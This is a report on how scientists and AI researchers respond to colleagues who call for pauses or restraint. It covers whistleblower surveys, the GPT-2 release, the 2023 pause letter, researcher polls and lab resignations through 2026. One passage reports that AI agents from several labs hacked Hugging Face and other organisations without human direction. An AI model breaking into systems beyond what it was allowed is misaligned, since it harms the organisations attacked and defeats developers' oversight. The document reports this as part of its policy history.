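In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Edwin Hollander (1958) asked why people expect leaders to uphold a group's norms but also give them the most freedom to change those norms. He argued that members build up credit by being competent and doing what the group expects, and use it up when they depart from those expectations. This credit lets some members break norms and keep their standing, but a member who runs out may lose their place in the group.

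Hollander later tested this by planting a confederate in groups of students solving problems together. The confederate was usually right and gained influence as the rounds went on, but he had less influence if he had flouted the group's procedures early.

Credit might help explain why physicists accepted from Breit in 1940 much of what they had not accepted from Szilard in 1939, but the war had started in between, and nobody measured either man's credit beforehand. Without such a measurement, it is too easy to assume that anyone whose request succeeded must have had enough credit.

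A critic's credit with colleagues is also of limited use when someone else makes the decision. The eminent advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could not overrule Truman. Hollander's idea is therefore more useful for predicting how peers will react to a critic than whether the critic's advice will be followed.

### What happened to scientists who reported misconduct

The best systematic evidence in this report on how speaking up harms those who do it comes from surveys of scientists who reported misconduct. In the mid-1990s the Research Triangle Institute surveyed 68 such whistleblowers for the Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct cases in biomedical research. It also surveyed 54 scientists whom investigators had cleared in other cases. The first column below comes from the Los Angeles Times' *A Question of Integrity* and the second from the Office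 of Research Integrity.

| | Reported misconduct (68) | Accused but cleared (54) |
|---|---|---|
| **Any negative consequence** | More than two-thirds | Three in five |
| **Ostracism by colleagues** | One in four | Just over one in five |
| **Reduced research support** | One in five | More than one in six |

The columns for whistleblowers and cleared scientists are surprisingly similar. Much of the harm may come from being at the centre of a dispute, whichever side one is on. Lubalin and Matheson (1999), in *The fallout*, found that whistleblowers had more and worse problems while the case was open. But most people in both groups reported little long-run effect on their careers, and the cleared scientists seemed to fare worse in mental and physical health.

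Two in five whistleblowers faced a countercharge or pressure to drop the allegation. About one in ten suffered severe consequences, such as dismissal, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Topics*. Yet three-quarters of those who faced retaliation said they would not hesitate to report misconduct again.

Formal and social sanctions have different sources. Among the cleared scientists, the worst outcomes, such as losing a job or being refused promotion, happened only with substantial involvement by the institution's officials, and rarely to people with tenure. Colleagues can stop inviting someone to collaborate without anyone's permission, and tenure does not protect against that. Publicity was also associated with worse outcomes, although serious cases are more likely to attract publicity.

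These figures are self-reported and cover only cases that reached the agency's files, so they leave out anyone who kept quiet for fear of retaliation. The agency later commissioned a follow-up, but confidentiality rules prevented it from handing over whistleblowers' names, so Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) interviewed 102 university research integrity officers instead for *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*. About a fifth of those who answered the question had dealt with a complainant whose colleagues were ostracising them, a situation the report files under "difficult complainants". Most of these officers moved the complainant to another job, which may have been kind but left the person who spoke up to bear the disruption.

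Retaliation also happens outside science. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of federal whistleblowers whose identity was known said they had experienced threats or reprisals, according to *Blowing The Whistle*, a report from the MSPB, the board that protects American civil servants.

These percentages don't predict what will happen to someone who asks for a pause. Someone who reports misconduct accuses one person of breaking a rule that everybody claims to accept, and universities have a procedure for handling the report. Someone who calls for restraint accuses nobody of cheating but threatens the livelihood of a whole group, and there is usually no procedure for handling that. Reporting misconduct probably makes fiercer personal enemies and calling for restraint makes more opponents, so it is hard to guess which is worse for the person who speaks up.

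### Silence chosen in advance

Fear can keep researchers quiet even when nobody punishes them. The sociologist Joanna Kempner studied scientists whose federal grants came under political attack in 2003. Members of Congress had questioned a few grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour, and a staff member then mistakenly sent NIH a list naming 157 researchers. NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and nobody lost funding.

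In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed everyone involved and received 82 replies (51 percent). Half of the respondents had since removed words such as "gay" or "AIDS" from the titles and summaries of grant applications. Seventeen percent had dropped studies, and 7 percent had recast them to seem less sensitive. Four people said they had changed jobs or left research because of the controversy. But about one in ten felt proud to be on the list, and some called it a badge of honour.

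Kempner calls all of this self-censorship, but much of it was researchers disguising their topics. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." The people most upset by the controversy may also have been the most likely to reply. Still, the study shows that a threat can change research even if no one carries out the threat.

That threat came from politicians, but colleagues can have a similar influence. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) drew on interviews with 41 academic researchers. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, they came from seven fields, including genetics and computer science, and 42 percent had faced public censure of their work. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits such as funding bans, and even more by unspoken rules about what they could study.

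*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* summarises a national survey of American faculty in which between 4 and 11 percent had faced discipline or the threat of it for their teaching or research, while 34 percent had felt pressure from peers to avoid controversial work. People with minority views may censor themselves most. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on every contested conclusion in the survey, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.35.

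Informal pressure can therefore restrain research without a moratorium or even a decision. But it stops work that is embarrassing or unpopular, which may not be dangerous. It could equally silence someone who thinks a popular line of research should stop. People in these studies were asked about topics and conclusions they avoid, not about doubts they keep to themselves, so the studies cannot show how often such critics stay silent. The study of the 2014 virus statements by Edelmann and colleagues comes closer, because its subjects had taken a public position on restraint, but it examined who signed, not how colleagues treated them afterwards.

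## How has the AI research field responded to calls to withhold, pause or give up work?

Bill Joy had plenty of credit, in Hollander's sense, when he asked technologists to give up part of their work. He was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of an early version of Unix, the operating system that ran many of the internet's first machines. He made the request in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in April 2000 in Wired, a magazine better known for enthusiasm about new technology.

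Joy compared nuclear weapons with three newer fields: genetics, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included AI. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but Joy expected the newer technologies to need only knowledge and ordinary equipment, so a small group could cause a disaster with them. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single accident could keep spreading. He did not trust defences either, because a shield of self-copying machines could go wrong in the same way as the machines it fought.

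Joy concluded that the only option left was relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons encouraged him. He wanted inspections that included private companies, and an oath for scientists and engineers like the one doctors take. Joy himself was not giving up much, since he planned to keep making software more reliable, though he wrote that he would have to stop if he came to think this work was dangerous.

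John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published a reply that year arguing that Joy had left society out. People shape technologies through markets, laws and protest, they wrote, so nobody can forecast the result from the technology alone. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until the public turned against it. This is a good argument against inevitability, but Joy's essay was an attempt to provoke that kind of public response. The argument is also weak against his worry about small groups, which can ignore public opinion.

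The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about most of the dangers but rejected his proposal to give up whole fields of research. Kurzweil argued that this would take a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would avoid particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In 2005 the two men, who still disagreed about relinquishing fields, wrote together in The New York Times to condemn the publication of the 1918 flu virus's genome.

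Joy's call for restraint got a great deal of attention, but none of the three fields stopped work. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years.

### Eric Drexler and the chemists

Joy had taken many of his fears about nanotechnology from Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules. It also warned that badly designed assemblers might copy themselves until they consumed the living world, which he called "gray goo". Drexler thought responsible countries should develop the technology first and prepare for its dangers, and he did not ask anyone to stop working on it.

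Chemists treated Eric Drexler as a threat. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that the molecular assemblers Drexler had proposed could not work, because their "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they handled and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already position molecules without them. In their last exchange, in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003, Smalley told him that "you and people around you have scared our children".

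Smalley feared that the public would turn against nanotechnology as a whole, much as Lanphier later feared for gene therapy. The same year, an early version of the nanotechnology funding bill would have ordered a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was possible. The final law ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead, which chemists were already doing. Drexler wrote in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines, but by then most people knew him for gray goo.

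Many chemists sincerely thought Drexler was wrong about the chemistry, and they might have dismissed him even if he had never written about gray goo. But the remark about children has nothing to do with chemistry. A frightening prediction was enough to make him unwelcome, even though he was asking for more research.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI, founded in 2015 with a promise to share its research, asked AI researchers to consider withholding some of their work. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page of fairly coherent text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It released a version less than a tenth the size of the largest one and held back the rest because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

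When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, some researchers thought the danger was hype. GPT-2 used known methods on a larger scale, and news stories about an AI too dangerous to release were good publicity. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others objected to the secrecy. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia accused OpenAI of doing the opposite of being open. Academics could not check the claims or build defences against the model without access to it, while some journalists had been allowed to try it.

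These complaints are in tension, since there is little need to defend against a model that is mostly hype. But OpenAI was asking outsiders to take the danger on trust, and scientists who followed the norms Merton described would have objected to that as well.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model that November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, had trained and released their own copy using about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to release a copy but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff. He thought that even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, undercutting the first attempt at caution would make the next one harder.

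Critics took the full release of GPT-2 as proof that the fears had been exaggerated. OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and thought the delay had given its partners time to study the risks. Both could be right, because nine months without a disaster is weak evidence of whether the caution was reasonable in February. The copy of the model made at Brown University is more informative. It showed that when others could afford to train such a model, one laboratory could delay access by only a few months by withholding its own.

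The leading American AI companies now generally keep the workings of their best models secret, largely because of commercial rivalry. Researchers who resented self-censorship for safety now face more secrecy than OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in 2020 only through its own servers. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months to protect its lead. Several Chinese companies, however, let anyone download their best models, and academic researchers still publish freely. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to consider the harm their work could do, but AI has no general system for reviewing papers for dangerous content before publication.

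### One researcher who stopped

In February 2020, while researchers were arguing on Twitter about the new NeurIPS rule, Joseph Redmon mentioned that he had given up computer vision. He had created YOLO, a fast and very popular program for finding objects in images. He wrote that he had loved the work, but that the military uses and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore". Two years earlier, he had ended a paper by asking what people would do with such detectors, and had noted that his funders included the US Navy's research office.

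Redmon asked nothing of anyone else, and many colleagues respected his decision. In April 2020 Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues in Taiwan published YOLOv4, and other groups have since released many more versions. Wiener had come to expect a similar outcome when he considered withholding results. Redmon could stop contributing, but his code was public and other people knew how to improve it.

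### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known call for a moratorium on AI a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Signers asked "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose one if those actors did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

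Signers included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and he was starting a new one at the time.

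Blue and Hogan place the letter in the tradition of Asilomar, where the same institute had held an invitation-only AI conference in 2017. They note that Berg's group halted experiments first and used the time to write rules. The AI conference instead produced 23 voluntary principles, and the call for a pause came six years later, when companies were already selling the technology.

That April, LeCun held an online discussion with Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, on why the pause was a bad idea. LeCun accepted regulation of products but not of research and development, and he compared the letter to a medieval church asking for a moratorium on the printing press. He thought systems like GPT-4 were far from human intelligence, so nobody yet knew enough about dangerous systems to make them safe. Ng argued that only governments could force every team to stop, and that they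 would set a terrible precedent by pausing a technology they did not understand.

Ng was right that the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. But the signers had half expected this, which is why they called on governments to step in if the laboratories did not. LeCun's objection was more basic. He was not persuaded of the danger, so he would not have changed his mind even if assured that rivals would stop too.

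Other critics of the pause letter wanted a different kind of restraint. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned about ever-larger language models, which they called "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. That paper was the first one cited in the pause letter. The four responded that the letter's signers were spreading hype about powerful digital minds and distracting people from present harms, such as exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose what they train on and to answer for the results.

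The two groups did not become allies, though a halt to larger models would have served both. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues on the parrots paper thought the reason for a pause mattered as much as the pause. They worried that if the public came to believe AI was nearly a superhuman mind, the companies would look more important and their ordinary failings would look trivial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, objected that a six-month pause was far too short, and wrote in Time that "we need to shut it all down".

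No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. No model clearly stronger than GPT-4 appeared in the following six months, but Google and Anthropic kept working on theirs throughout, so the gap more likely reflects how long such models take to build than compliance with the letter.

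### How the request changed

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). This time the heads of the major AI companies signed, including Altman, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. Signing meant acknowledging the danger but did not commit them to any specific action.

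Scientists then began asking governments to create institutions. In September 2024, a group warned that people could lose control of AI and proposed national authorities to respond to incidents, followed by an international body (Fortune, 2024). A year later, some 200 experts and former politicians asked for international "red lines" by 2026 to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI, and behaviour such as a system replicating itself without human involvement. They suggested possible routes to a treaty but did not demand concrete steps, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

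The October 2025 statement on superintelligence again called for a halt, but only to the development of something nobody had built. The prohibition would last until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The 2023 letter had asked laboratories to stop immediately, for a fixed time, at a level of capability that already existed. Researchers could support the new statement and continue nearly all their work. Hinton, who had not signed the 2023 letter, signed the 2025 statement with Bengio, Russell and public figures from across politics and religion. No leader of an AI company had signed by the end of October.

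The hard part is deciding where superintelligence begins. A company could insist that its next model is well short of it, then say the same about the model after that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the following month, tries to solve this with a treaty that would cover all the relevant companies and governments.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by AI company employees, was more modest still. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. By the time it had 1,171 signatures, OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it.

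That summer also brought the kind of evidence that earlier signers had lacked. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Anthropic and Google then each disclosed that their models had broken into three organisations, and Meta reported one such case, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models after the Hugging Face incident. The incident seems to have led OpenAI to do some of what 30,000 signers had failed to bring about.

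On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter about these failures. They asked developers to initially isolate models capable of cyberattacks from outside networks, under independent oversight. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. David Lie, a signer from the University of Toronto, said the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

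This proposal is much closer to the rules that came out of Asilomar than to the pause proposed in 2023. Nobody would have to stop training models, and a laboratory could check its own compliance. Six large AI companies had signed a White House accord the month before with no formal means of enforcement, but the scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough.

LeCun did not sign this letter either. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) summarised his view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. He may be right, but the signers were asking for better engineering. The incidents are a bigger problem for the distinction he drew in 2023 between research and products, because several of these models caused damage during testing, before they were released.

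Governments have so far been more willing to discuss institutions than a slowdown. Two weeks before the letter came out, Canada's AI minister suggested an international board with some of the same duties. The Trump administration has rejected a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys reach more of the field than open letters and angry replies, which come from people who chose to speak, though surveys have their own problems. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at top AI conferences and journals four times: 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 researchers from over 90 countries. Tech Brew (2025) published figures on the speed of AI development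 that apparently come from the same survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest survey this November.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (1,321 answered this question) | Probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
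| AI Impacts, 2023 (675 answered this question) | Which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make you "most optimistic for humanity's future"? | Slower 35%, current speed 27%, faster 38% |
| International survey (over 4,000) | "What worries you most about AI?" (answered in the respondent's own words) | 3% named existential risk |
| Survey reported in April 2025 | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | Yes 29%, no about 40% |
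| Survey reported in November 2026 | Views on slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

The 5 percent figure, whose exact wording appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), made headlines and drew criticism. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, but only around one in seven answered, and people worried about AI might have been keener to reply. The organisers paid respondents and said little about the content in the invitation, which should have reduced any such bias without removing it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American society, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions were framed from the viewpoint of people who fear catastrophe. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

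The answers are also inconsistent, which a higher response rate would not fix. Another group of respondents in 2023 estimated the chance that humans would cause the same disaster by failing to control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice the first group's, although losing control is only one way AI could cause it. The numbers are better evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than of how likely it is.

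The 3 percent in the international survey is consistent with this, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and still name disinformation as their biggest worry. RAI UK notes that a larger group mentioned the control or "alignment" of future AI, meaning whether it will pursue what people intend.

In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, the question about speed is more relevant to the reception of the pause letter than the one about extinction. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of being the only one to hold back. Even so, only 35 percent preferred a slower pace. Another 38 percent wanted a faster one, but with 675 answers, the gap of about 4 points is within the margin of error of roughly 6. LeCun and Ng therefore spoke for a large part of the field, but so did the letter's signers, and rivalry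 between laboratories does not explain the split.

The later surveys do not clearly show a swing towards restraint. The 2025 figures are compatible with no change at all, because a researcher who was happy with the speed of development in 2023 could also have said that AI should not be developed "as quickly as possible". The November 2026 result is stronger evidence, because slowing or stopping frontier development means changing course. However, it combines slowing and stopping, which are very different requests, and it came after a summer of hacking incidents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 responses as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which offers some support for a swing towards restraint.

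Smaller studies help show what researchers would accept. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. More than three-quarters of those who replied agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also asked when people should build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the answer choices, which range from "never" through "eventually, but not soon" to as fast as possible. Including the middle options was sensible because a simple question about a pause wouldn't identify people who want AGI built later.

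Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They split over whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make AI companies' work more transparent. Many feared that progress would speed up out of public view. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier AI companies, who would be doing the automating.

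## How have AI companies and their staff treated colleagues who call for a slowdown?

Researchers at frontier AI companies who call for a slowdown usually have more to lose than academics who do. Part of their pay is equity that vests only after they have worked for a set period. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). A successful call for restraint could make those shares worth much less.

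Employees also owe their company confidentiality, so they often cannot publish the evidence behind a warning. Employees who want to study the most capable models need unreleased systems and a great deal of computing power, and they lose access to both if they leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, which employees normally regard as their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

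OpenAI backed down within days of the news coverage. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity, though Vox then published company documents that included such terms and had his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity, and it released most former employees from their promises. Nobody knows how many of them had kept quiet until then, because the agreement stopped them from saying so.

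That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who go public after other channels have failed. Although the letter did not call for research restraint, the four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

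Ordinary whistleblower law was little help to these employees. It protects people who report lawbreaking, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, and the risks the employees feared were not illegal. Under California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, a company may not punish staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and only reports made to officials or inside the company. It would probably not help a researcher who trains models and posts a warning on social media. In August 2026 federal protection was still only a proposal in Congress.

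Even with a good law, employees would struggle to prove that they were fired for raising concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering objections of their own can tell who is right.

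### Departures from 2023 to early 2026

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He said that Google had acted responsibly.

Later departures were more accusatory. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with him, left after disputes over how much to prioritize safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning about the state of the world. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared how far several of these warnings spread. The last figure in the table comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

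| | Warning | Reach | Public response from the company's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton, Google, May 2023** | Put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent | A newspaper interview | Google's chief scientist thanked him for his work |
| **Leike, OpenAI, May 2024** | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views | Altman said he was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do |
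| **Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026** | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours | Little or none |
| **Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026** | The companies were "gambling with our lives" | 169 million views in five days | Two research leaders agreed, then the chief executive |

People who quit one AI company in protest have often joined or founded another. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence safely. Jacob Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and later gave up on both companies.

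### What Coxon asked for

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

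*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with rivals but expected that any company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

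Coxon wanted governments to take the decision away from companies. He wrote that this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed him, said that Coxon and others who shared his view wanted a slowdown coordinated by the United States, China and other leading economies (PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026)).

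Critics could question his standing because he had spent only four months at Anthropic and did not work on safety. But by leaving then, he gave up his Anthropic shares, which vest after six months, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity.

### Agreement from people who stayed

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not at first respond to the Associated Press. Some of their employees commented without waiting for an official statement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a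 plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff members said the companies should slow down.

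Joe Benton also called the account broadly accurate. Lichtenberg and paddo count him among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, but he had left the company's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that many former colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building and felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place.

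Benton wanted less than Coxon did, and thought that holding progress at its current pace, instead of letting it accelerate, could be a win. He believed that engineers could build the means to do this, but that politicians lacked the will and companies lacked legal protection, because an agreement among competitors to hold back could break antitrust law. He also doubted that anyone would find the will while only the companies could see how fast their models were improving. He therefore put more weight on disclosure and independent checks, and was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems.

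David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in The Atlantic at the start of October. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", which he thought was no longer safe. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin 2026, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

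In experiments, people who feel under threat tend to doubt the loyalty of a member who criticizes their group. Both companies were under heavy competitive pressure, so one would expect a worse reception. Perhaps it helped that Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic already shared his premise and had been telling each other what he told the public.

Coxon's remedy won much less support. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". A day earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had written that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He called for coordinated limits among companies and eventually among countries, but he rejected a ban, and Anthropic would go on building in the meantime. Paddo's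 conclusion that Amodei accepted the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite therefore goes too far. The Paris physicists of 1939 had been similarly polite about Szilard's proposal, which they called "very reasonable".

### Pacing the Frontier

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, far more employees had signed a milder request. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, with 1,134 signatures. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

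They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say what the tools were or when anyone should use them. Outside experts told Nolan that one need was a neutral way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

The statement did not demand that any company slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause". Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

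The number of signers reached 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Sutskever. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing.

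Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for the tools the petition called for. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would have to pace it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, Axios reported. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day Meta's chief AI scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026)).

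The text was vague enough that people who disagreed about what should happen next could sign it. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee signed while promising to fight any attempt at a permanent pause. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

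Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signers were "softpedaling". They had opened by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge was likely to collapse would not begin by saying that it could dramatically improve people's commutes.

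### Had dissent become the majority view?

Although many executives were on the list, the number of signatures does not show that most people in the industry now wanted restraint. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| | Share who signed | Signers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
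| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

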